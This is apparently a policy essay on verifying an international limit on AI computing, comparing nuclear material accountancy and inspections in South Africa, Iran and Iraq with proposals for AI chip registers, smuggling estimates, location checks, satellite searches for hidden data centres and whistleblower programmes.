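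Much of that second group is in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own. Chinese inspectors at the gates of Taiwanese plants would raise a question of sovereignty that Soviet inspectors in Utah never did, so a neutral agency would probably have to do the counting there. Another difficulty is that the draft treaty would let China buy chips without assuring it that it could buy the machines to make them. China has spent years trying to escape foreign suppliers and might well refuse those terms, but offering it more equipment would increase the chipmaking capacity that worries the drafters.

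## Accounting for existing stock and following transfers

A production count covers only what a factory makes after inspectors arrive. Earlier output is already in silos, warehouses or data centres, and later output can change hands many times. A limit on total holdings therefore also needs a baseline declaration, in which each party lists what it already holds, and a running record of transfers. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with both.

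### Balancing the books at a nuclear plant

The IAEA divides a nuclear plant into material balance areas, zones small enough for the operator to measure everything that enters or leaves. For each zone, over a fixed period, the operator:

1. measures the opening inventory, *PB*;
2. adds everything the zone receives, *X*;
3. subtracts everything it ships out, *Y*;
4. measures what is physically there at the end, *PE*.

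Inspectors audit these records and repeat some of the measurements. The first three steps give the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. The gap between the books and the closing measurement is the material unaccounted for, or MUF. In the notation of the U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*,

*MUF* = (*PB* + *X* − *Y*) − *PE*.

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, so its books show 300 kg. If the operator finds only 260 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kg, or five significant quantities. But the plant dissolves fuel rods in acid, some plutonium sticks to the pipes or leaves with the waste, and every measurement has an error. A 1 per cent uncertainty on 8 tonnes is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so a 40 kg gap is unremarkable. A gap of zero would not be very reassuring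 either, since a measurement error in the other direction could hide a theft.

If 80 kg is one standard deviation, a theft must be at least about 3.3 times that amount, or 263 kg, for inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it with no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. That is enough for some 33 bombs.

One plant of this size is Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, which could separate 7 tonnes of plutonium a year when fully operational, according to *Japan Moves to Reduce Plutonium Reserves Amid International Concern*. PNNL, an American national laboratory, describes how the Barnwell plant in the United States, with a planned capacity of 5 tonnes of fuel a day, already strained the IAEA's detection goals in the late 1970s.

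One remedy is to balance the accounts more often. The same plant handles about 667 kg in a month, so a 1 per cent error is 6.7 kg, less than one significant quantity. This helps detect a sudden theft but is less useful against a slow one, because the monthly errors accumulate. If they are independent, the uncertainty over twelve months is 6.7 × √12, or about 23 kg. If they all come from one badly calibrated instrument, they add up to the original 80 kg. CNIC's *Data*, from a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, notes that even when the MUF is below one significant quantity each year, the total can exceed that amount over several years.

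Seals and cameras can make it unnecessary to repeat a measurement, though they can't make it more accurate. Once inspectors have weighed a canister of plutonium oxide and sealed it, they can count it as an item, checking only that it is still there and that nobody has opened it. The U.S. Department of Energy notes that material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero in a zone that contains only such items, and that any other result means something is wrong. The IAEA uses the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record showing that the items are still there and unopened.

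### Reconstructing South Africa's inventory

The formula requires an opening inventory, which is hard to establish when a plant has run for years without inspectors. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA its first inventory that autumn. Its pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba had made highly enriched uranium from the late 1970s until early 1990 with no outside monitoring.

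The inspectors measured the uranium on hand and then used the plant's operating records to work out how much it could have produced. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into an enriched product and depleted waste, known as tails, without creating or destroying any uranium-235. So

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the tails.

If the records of feed and tails are reliable, inspectors can calculate the product and compare it with the declaration. But with 100 tonnes of tails, an error of only 0.02 percentage points in their uranium-235 content changes the calculated product by 20 kg of uranium-235, most of a significant quantity.

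The IAEA at first found an apparent discrepancy in South Africa's uranium-235 balance. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it accepted safeguards. Inspectors then gained access to former weapons sites, staff and further records. Later that year the IAEA concluded that the balance was consistent with the uranium feed, given the uncertainties in the old data.

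This is the most encouraging precedent for a late baseline, but the conditions were unusually good. One small plant had made all the bomb uranium, its records survived, and the government had already decided to give up the weapons and wanted the world to believe it. Even so, the inspectors could judge only that the declared inventory was consistent with the records, and could not confirm an exact figure. A government that wanted to hide material could have falsified those records to show a smaller inventory, and inspectors would then have had to rely on the forgers making a mistake.

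### Counting rotor tubes in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers accounted for the inputs of enrichment as well as the enriched uranium. Iran agreed to limit enrichment to 3.67 per cent and its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kg for 15 years. Those limits applied to declared plants, so the deal also had the IAEA keep two longer-lasting accounts of enrichment inputs to make a secret plant harder to supply.

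For 25 years, the agency would monitor uranium ore concentrate, the powder that mills extract from ore. Inspectors would follow all the concentrate that Iran produced or imported until it reached a declared conversion plant. For 20 years, they would also monitor centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows. A rotor tube is the thin cylinder that spins inside a centrifuge, and bellows are flexible joints that connect sections of the tube in some designs. Both must survive extreme speeds, so few workshops can make them.

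Iran had to hand over an initial inventory of these parts and report every change. Inspectors could count and number them, including those already inside centrifuges. Iran also had to declare the machines that made the parts, such as the flow-forming machines that shape metal tubes, and allow continuous monitoring. These machines resemble the Bucy report's keystone equipment, except that their owner had consented to monitoring.

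The two accounts reinforced each other, because a hidden enrichment plant would have needed both uranium missing from one and rotor tubes missing from the other. Iran could still have defeated the scheme with parts or uranium concentrate hidden before the first declaration, so the scheme also relied on intelligence and inspections elsewhere.

The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's additional monitoring, and in June 2022 it had the related cameras removed. The IAEA then reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotor tubes, bellows and ore concentrate. Ordinary safeguards on the enriched uranium continued. By 2025 inspectors knew the declared uranium stock to within a fraction of a kilogram but did not know how many centrifuges Iran had made.

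### An inventory nobody can check

On 13 June 2025 Israel began twelve days of strikes on Iran, which the United States joined. Until then, the IAEA had inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency calculated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities, which is consistent with IAEA director general Rafael Grossi's estimate that the stock could supply up to ten bombs if enriched further.

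A state must still account for its nuclear material after an attack. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* explains that Iran's safeguards agreement required it to send a special report on the location and condition of its material after such an event. Iran sent no report and suspended cooperation. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. Inspectors visited several undamaged sites. Iran then halted the agreement when the United Nations reimposed sanctions later that month.

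The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but in February 2026 the agency could only look at commercial satellite images. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) describes regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex near Isfahan, where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The agency couldn't tell what the vehicles were doing. A second war began at the end of that month.

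By 13 November 2026, seventeen months after the first strikes, the situation had worsened. Grossi wrote in a report to member states that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. The Business Times reports that inspectors could not locate or verify the 440.9 kg, or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September. The agency also did not know the exact location of a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it had planned to inspect on the day the bombing began.

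None of this proves diversion. Grossi said in June that the widespread impression was that the uranium had stayed near Isfahan. But an inventory quickly becomes less useful when nobody can check it. Inspectors could reconstruct much of the uranium account if Iran presented all the material for measurement. If 50 kg were missing, they would have to decide whether it was buried under rubble or had been diverted to a workshop.

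Iran's objection is also relevant to any future register, because an enemy could use an accurate inventory to choose targets. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings. Iran did not meet all its obligations, and the secrecy it prefers would also suit a bomb programme, but other governments will have noticed what followed the findings.

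### How many AI chips exist

Chips should be much easier to account for than plutonium, which sticks to pipes, because they are separate objects that can in principle be counted exactly. But manufacturers sold millions of them before anyone kept an international register, so there is no opening inventory.

The best public substitute comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the inputs to AI. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used its data to describe a world stock of 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million had a known owner. They attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners. These figures are evidently H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI puts cumulative sales at the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. An inspector counting physical chips would get a different total. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*,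 the cloud company CoreWeave owned about 520,000 physical chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 852,000 H100s.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Others, including unknown owners | 3.36 million | 17% |

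Concentrated ownership makes a baseline easier to establish, because inspectors could cover more than three quarters of the stock by auditing seven American companies. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

But nobody has traced the 15.7 million as an auditor would. Epoch AI starts with the revenue of Nvidia and other vendors, converts it to chips using estimated prices, and divides the chips among buyers using analysts' estimates and company accounts. Large buyers pay less per chip, so they get more chips than the average price implies. If they take a share *h* of sales at a discount *d*, they get (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many per dollar. With half the market and a discount of 5 to 10 per cent, that is 3 to 6 per cent more. Epoch AI inferred the chips CoreWeave added in 2025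 from its electrical capacity, and estimated that the company had 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation. A cross-check using the ratio of computing capacity to power at another data centre gave 734,000.

These methods are sensible, and Epoch AI publishes its uncertainties. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, most of its intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two. Epoch AI has also made bookkeeping mistakes, including one it corrected in April 2026. It had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from another category, which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent (*Changelog*, 2026).

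Ownership also differs from location and use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing power, hardly appear. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located data centres containing only 15 per cent of the stock. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million chips were in use at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to operation. Inspectors who counted only working chips would therefore find a fifth of the stock missing merely because those chips were not yet in operation.

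The totals are also out of date. Computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 20.2 million would become about 67 million by the end of 2026.

### What a 1 per cent gap would allow

Suppose a baseline declaration covers 99 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025. The missing 1 per cent would be 202,000 H100-equivalents. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, so the missing chips would be enough for roughly 70 such runs at once.

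The acceptable gap depends on the limit. The table divides the 202,000 missing chips by the number needed for a 100-day run of each size. The last column shows the smallest share of the stock that would supply one run.

| Prohibited run | Clusters from a 1% gap | Share of the stock needed for one run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 700 | 0.0014% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 70 | 0.014% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 | 0.14% |
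| 10²⁷ FLOP | Fewer than 1 | 1.4% |

An inventory as accurate as a careful commercial audit could be enough for a treaty with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the inventory could miss no more than one chip in 70,000, and no count of existing hardware is likely to be that accurate. Negotiators should therefore settle the limit and the accuracy of the baseline inventory together. These figures assume that one party could assemble all the missing chips. If ten thousand university departments had each forgotten 20 old chips, those chips would not pose a threat.

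If a register covered only new chips and the total stock kept growing 3.3-fold each year, chips sold before the register began would make up just 9 per cent of the stock after two years. They would also be older and more likely to fail. But however many newer chips there were, twenty million unregistered H100-equivalents could still train thousands of models at 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Chips that left the books

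Smuggling shows how large the gaps can become. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects evidence from courts and journalists that chips went to China despite American export controls.

| Case | Basis | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | Plea agreement | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| Supermicro employees | Indictment | About 80,000 | About 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | Press investigation | About 50,000 | About 111,000 |
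| All diversion cases collected | Mixed | About 157,000 | About 282,000 |

Federal prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. The indictment gives a dollar value only for the servers that allegedly arrived in China in April and May 2025, which were worth $510 million. Prosecutors also alleged that the front company had nowhere to store or use so many servers, which a check of its premises might have revealed.

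The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how material accountancy applies to chips. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 chips as material unaccounted for (MUF). Measurement error can't explain this gap, but the missing chips could be in storage or at an unvisited site, and nobody has proved that they went to China. Megaspeed and Supermicro, both contested cases, account for about nine tenths of the alleged total of 282,000.

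Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers used two methods. They scaled up the known diversions to account for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. They also multiplied the number of black-market vendors in China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. The first method assumes a detection rate with a median of 25 per cent, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 of the chips allegedly diverted did reach China, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply a total of 250,000, and a rate of 10 per cent would imply 2 million.

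The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The quantities sellers claimed implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called these vendor data patchy and probably unreliable. The two approaches roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but the range is still several hundred thousand chips either way.

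Even Epoch AI's lower bound exceeds 1 per cent of the world stock. Fewer chips might leak under a treaty than under export controls, because reselling restricted chips is legal inside China, but a Chinese government that had signed an agreement would be expected to stop it. This advantage would disappear if that government were itself cheating.

Smuggled chips also complicate the first declaration. A Chinese company that reported them would expose its suppliers to American prosecution and perhaps lose the chips. Negotiators who want an accurate baseline would probably have to offer an amnesty for hardware declared by a certain date. The US government would dislike this because it would reward buyers who had evaded its controls.

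### Building a register

Of the eight proposals for an AI agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of where chips are, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. Without such measures, a register would mostly record the holdings of honest owners.

A useful register entry would give the chip's identity, owner, operator and site. The seller and the buyer would report each transfer separately, and a missing or mismatched report would prompt an inquiry. Nuclear accountants compare shippers' and receivers' figures in the same way. Chips would stay on the register until inspectors had seen them destroyed, because otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrap.

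For the existing stock, inspectors could follow the South African method and work out what should exist. They would start with the records of chip foundries, memory makers and packagers, match these with sales records, and then visit the sites. Many of the relevant records belong to companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so a Chinese buyer could not rewrite them, an advantage the inspectors at Valindaba did not have. Huawei's production is the exception, because its records and customers are mostly in China.

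Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin without new technology by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras, as in plutonium stores, to ensure that none leave. Counting serial numbers alone is not enough. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told a congressional committee that smugglers expecting an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

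A cryptographic identity is harder to copy than a label. The manufacturer stores a secret number, the private key, inside the chip. An inspector sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip uses its key to produce an answer that the inspector can check against a public record. A different chip can't produce that answer unless someone has extracted the key.

### Checking location from a distance

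The same exchange can show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends a challenge and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds cannot have come from more than 100 × *t* km away. If a server in Singapore gets its answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even a radio signal travelling at the speed of light would take more than 17 milliseconds.

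An owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but not nearer. Scher and Thiergart identify theft of the private key as the main weakness. With the key, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. They conclude that chips would probably need better protection against tampering, either through new designs or a second processor beside an existing chip.

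Evidence from practice is limited. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers they thought were at risk of diversion. Such devices track a box and can stop transmitting once someone finds them. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that uses response times to estimate which country a chip is in. Customers would choose whether to install it. A demonstration with willing customers shows that the timing method works, but a smuggler would not install the software, and a state would have far more resources to attack the key.

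By the end of 2025, no American law required location checks. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require them for export-controlled chips and make exporters report suspected diversion. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks but did not require them.

China objected before any tracking requirement existed. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The complaint served Beijing's interest in promoting domestic chips, but it was not unreasonable. A buyer who cannot inspect the firmware has to trust an American company's word that the function reports only a location. The buyer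 also has to trust that Washington could not later order the company to add a way to switch the chip off.

A mutual agreement could address part of this objection. Both governments could run the timing servers and examine the firmware. They could also limit the check to a general location, which would make the register less useful as a list of targets. But chips on an isolated military network would still not respond, and neither would spares in a warehouse, so a timing server could not distinguish between them. Inspectors would have to visit every large group of unresponsive chips, which brings back the problem of access that location checks are meant to avoid.

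## Searching for undeclared plants and stockpiles

A chip register, like a plutonium account, covers only what somebody has entered in it. Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that the accounts for one set of plants can balance while the state runs a second set with its own materials and staff, because nothing moves between the two.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors visited the research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year, mainly to check the highly enriched fuel for two research reactors. They never found any fuel missing, including at an inspection in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

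Since the early 1980s, Iraq had also been working in secret to enrich uranium with electromagnets, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no reason to enter. The method came from the Manhattan Project, which used it to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The operator turns uranium into a beam of ions (charged atoms) and sends it through a magnetic field in a vacuum. The field bends the beam into a circle of radius

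*r* = √(2*mV* / *q*) / *B*,

where *m* is the mass of an ion, *q* its charge, *V* the voltage that accelerated it and *B* the strength of the field. Heavier ions follow a slightly wider circle, by about 0.64 per cent for uranium-238 compared with uranium-235. In Iraq's larger machines, with a radius of 1.2 m, the two beams were only about 15 mm apart after half a turn, where separate collectors caught them.

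Electromagnetic separation enriches uranium using large magnets, but each machine yields very little and uses a great deal of electricity. The United States stopped using the method to make bomb uranium soon after the Second World War and declassified most of the design. Export controls concentrated on parts for centrifuges and gaseous diffusion plants, since few people expected anyone to return to electromagnetic separation. The method needs large pieces of iron, vacuum pumps and power supplies, which ordinary industry also uses. Iraq built a production plant at Tarmiya that used this method and began a twin at Ash Sharqat. Western intelligence agencies did not recognise Tarmiya's purpose before the Gulf War.

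After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. A defector described the magnet programme, and in June 1991 a team near Fallujah photographed trucks carrying the equipment while Iraqi guards fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted the programme in July. It had made a little over a kilogram of low-enriched uranium, containing less than 100 grams of uranium-235, far short of the 25 kg in a significant quantity.

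Iraq disclosed more in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. It admitted that in August 1990 it had begun a crash effort to make one bomb from the safeguarded reactor fuel. Iraqi engineers were already preparing to take the fuel when inspectors counted it that November and correctly found none missing.

The 1946 consultants had warned that inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory using an unfamiliar principle. Iraq's method was described in textbooks, but experts had dismissed it as wasteful. Waste matters much less to a state that wants a few bombs than to a company that sells reactor fuel. Anyone choosing a machine as a control point should therefore ask whether a violator needs it, as well as whether an efficient producer would use it.

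Uranium was still necessary, so the scarce-input argument still held for it. But the accounting was incomplete, because full safeguards began only when uranium was pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. Iraq could therefore extract its own uranium from phosphate rock without inspectors tracking it from the start.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA already had the right to request a special inspection at an undeclared site, but it had not used this right in Iraq. It used it in 1993 to request access to two suspected waste sites in North Korea, after samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

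In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can adopt on top of its ordinary safeguards agreement.

| | Ordinary safeguards | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also uranium mines, related research without nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, makers of centrifuge parts, and exports of listed equipment |
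| Access | Agreed points in declared plants | Any place on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already there |
| Environmental sampling | Where inspectors already have access | Also at other locations that the agency names |

The wider declarations give inspectors more statements to test. If a state describes a building as a warehouse, a satellite image of its cooling equipment can reveal a discrepancy. Faster access gives the state less time to prepare for a visit.

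In environmental sampling, an inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth and a laboratory checks the cloth for uranium particles, often about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The proportions of isotopes in a single particle show how far the uranium has been enriched. In August 2003 inspectors took samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, which Iran had extensively renovated after delaying their access. They still found enriched uranium, and Iran admitted in October that it had tested centrifuges there. But the particles alone did not show where the enrichment had taken place. Iran said the highly enriched particles came from contaminated imported parts, and the IAEA later judged that explanation largely consistent with its evidence.

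More than 140 states now have an additional protocol in force. Once the IAEA has done enough work in one of these states, it can conclude that it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material there. For states with only an ordinary safeguards agreement, it reports only on declared material. However, the protocol is voluntary, and inspectors still need a reason to go to one building instead of another.

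Inspectors of AI would have no equivalent of the uranium particle to look for. A training run leaves no residue in the building, and chips used for forbidden work look like any others. But an operating data centre must draw electricity and shed heat, and outsiders can look for both.

### Three ways around a limit on chips

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. They identify three ways a party could defeat this: running forbidden work at a monitored site (escape from the control regime), sending new chips to an unmonitored site (uncontrolled acquisition), or using older chips at a secret site (hidden capacity).

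They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the limit on training runs falls. At a monitored site, inspectors track each chip, so a lower limit raises their costs, but the method still works. If they can't tell what the chips are doing, the last resort is to cut the power. The parties can track the production of new chips at a handful of companies and, at worst, stop it. A lower limit might eventually let somebody make adequate chips in a secret fab, but the fab would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips.

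Shutting sites down as a last resort does not work for hidden capacity, because nobody can switch off a site they have not found. As the limit falls, smaller and more ordinary-looking sites start to matter, so inspectors have more buildings to check. They need to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, if tracking of new chips works perfectly. If any new chips escape tracking, inspectors have to keep looking.

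This ranking is convincing as a claim about physical size, but less certain as a prediction of what would fail first in practice. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that parties successfully carry out controls on known sites and new chips, and do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop a regime before technical limits do.

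Searching for hidden sites has also received less attention than monitoring known ones. All eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include ways to prevent forbidden work at monitored sites, but two of them, the "pause button" and *Keep the Future Human*, include no measure for finding hidden sites.

### How small a site can outsiders find?

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and has to release nearly all of it as heat. Its chips fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but cooling them takes rows of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious, though a site with fewer chips would not show this sign.

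| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Satellites | Aircraft | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Likely to find it; hard to hide | Likely to find it, with finer detail | Very large load, though some smelters and cryptocurrency mines match it |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly find it, from its cooling equipment | Mostly find it, with finer detail | Visible, but not obviously AI |
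| 1,000 | 1 MW | Doubtful; its chillers resemble those of a hotel or hospital | Doubtful, for the same reason | Resembles a large supermarket or cold store |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign; it fits in a 12-metre container | No distinctive sign | Lost among millions of commercial customers |

The table applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be difficult to hide.

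A state can use satellites without anyone's permission. Aircraft can capture details of a few centimetres and view a building from the side, but they show only its exterior, and the state under suspicion can close its airspace. To get electricity records, investigators need the utility's cooperation. A data centre appears in these records as a high load that stays flat day and night, but so do paper mills and chip fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low, and a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Imagery and electricity records can each narrow the list of sites that the other produces, since a building with ordinary cooling may have an odd electricity record.

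Seismic and acoustic sensors can detect the vibration of compressors and fans, including those underground, but somebody has to place the sensors nearby. They can help confirm a suspicion about a known site but are of little use for searching a whole country.

The figure of 10,000 rests largely on one open-source study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centres or not. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Those four misses are weak evidence, because a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four out of four about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten add that one study can show that detection is possible at 10 MW but cannot establish the smallest site anyone could find.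 Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and secret sources, but they might do worse against a state that hides its data centres, which the study did not test.

Even a low rate of false alarms makes a search harder. Suppose a program examines 100,000 buildings, one of which is a secret data centre, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Inspectors would have to sort through about 1,000 wrong addresses to find the right one. They can't demand entry to all of them, so they need other evidence to shorten the list.

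Satellite images are more reliable for checking declared sites than for finding undeclared ones, because a declaration tells inspectors where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using them alongside other verification methods, as an independent check on building permits and company statements.

### Which training runs would fit

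A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2,900 H100s for 100 days and draws 3 MW, so it would fit in a site much smaller than those that satellites reliably find.

An undetected site just under 10 MW, with roughly 10,000 H100s, could complete about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Of the limits proposed for AI, only those at 10²⁷ FLOP are clearly above this. For the stricter limits, satellites can help with the search but aren't enough on their own.

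The detection threshold is also in megawatts, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI extrapolated trends in hardware efficiency to a very large future project and estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, or about 0.27 kW each, compared with 1 kW for an H100. At this efficiency, a 10 MW site would hold about 36,000 H100-equivalents and finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 80 days. If satellites detected exactly the same buildings as before, more than three times as much computing would go unnoticed.

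### Chips or sites?

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because the sites may be too small to find. If developers can link distant sites, 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each could do the work of one with 100,000. Each of the smaller sites would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if splitting the work made it 30 per cent more expensive, a government determined to cheat could afford it.

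It is less clear whether such a run would work well at that scale. Scher and Thiergart cite Google's training of Gemini Ultra across several data centres, but Google connected them over its own fast network. They base their expectation for slower connections mostly on small experiments, and describe their reading of that research as cursory.

They also argue that chips are closer to what the agreement limits. When they wrote in 2024, more than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI, though AI's share has probably grown since. A rule that opened every medium-sized data centre to inspection would cover many that have no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. Inspectors who got in would look for AI chips anyway. Finally, fewer than 20 fabs make the chips, while hundreds or thousands of data centres could hold them.

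This is a strong case for making chips the main control point, though Scher and Thiergart also want inspectors to watch data centre construction. Production tracking misses older chips, so inspectors have to rely on declarations and sales records for those. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that researchers have not yet matched to a company, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They take this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose, because a million H100s would draw about 1 GW, a hundred times the power of the smallest site that satellites reliably find.

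Chip tracking and site searches partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Investigators can infer from a large gap in the chip accounts that there may be something to look for, and roughly how big it could be. If they find a suspicious building, they can compare it with those accounts.

### What people and purchase records add

Iraq's secret programmes came to light partly because people talked. A data centre needs builders, electricians and engineers, and a training run needs researchers with rare skills, any of whom might talk too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six possible layers of verification for large-scale AI. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The other three rely on security features in chips or on devices attached to the chips. Governments could start using the first three much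 sooner because they need no new chip technology.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts whistleblowers first among the measures against covert projects. He suggests anonymous channels, asylum for informants and their families, and rewards. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. CNAS recommends a similar incentive scheme against chip smuggling. However, SEC informants usually report companies to a government that wants the information, whereas an engineer in a state project would be reporting the government itself, perhaps at the risk of execution.

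The number of people involved makes a large difference. Suppose that each of *n* insiders has an independent chance *p* of reporting the project in a given year. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p*, each insider's chance of exposing the project in a given year, is 0.5 per cent, a project with 200 insiders has a 63 per cent chance of exposure within a year, while one with 20 has a 10 per cent chance. The larger project has only about a 24 per cent chance of exposure within 100 days, so a training run could well finish before anyone reported it. These percentages are illustrative, and they overstate the chance of exposure by assuming that insiders act independently. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them, so if one person stays silent, the others probably will too. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear for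 this reason.

Interviews are useful because it is hard for several people to keep a false story consistent. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the plants they visit. Scher would extend interviews to researchers with the relevant skills, whom he estimates to number in the tens of thousands. He also considers adding lie detectors. American intelligence agencies use polygraphs, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. A false result could end an innocent person's career, so a failed test would be a poor basis for anything beyond further questions.

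Purchase records can help when no informant comes forward. Financial investigators could look for chip rentals, unusual hiring, or servers delivered to a company with no apparent use for them. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that these records identify an owner more often than an address, and that small sites leave fewer records.

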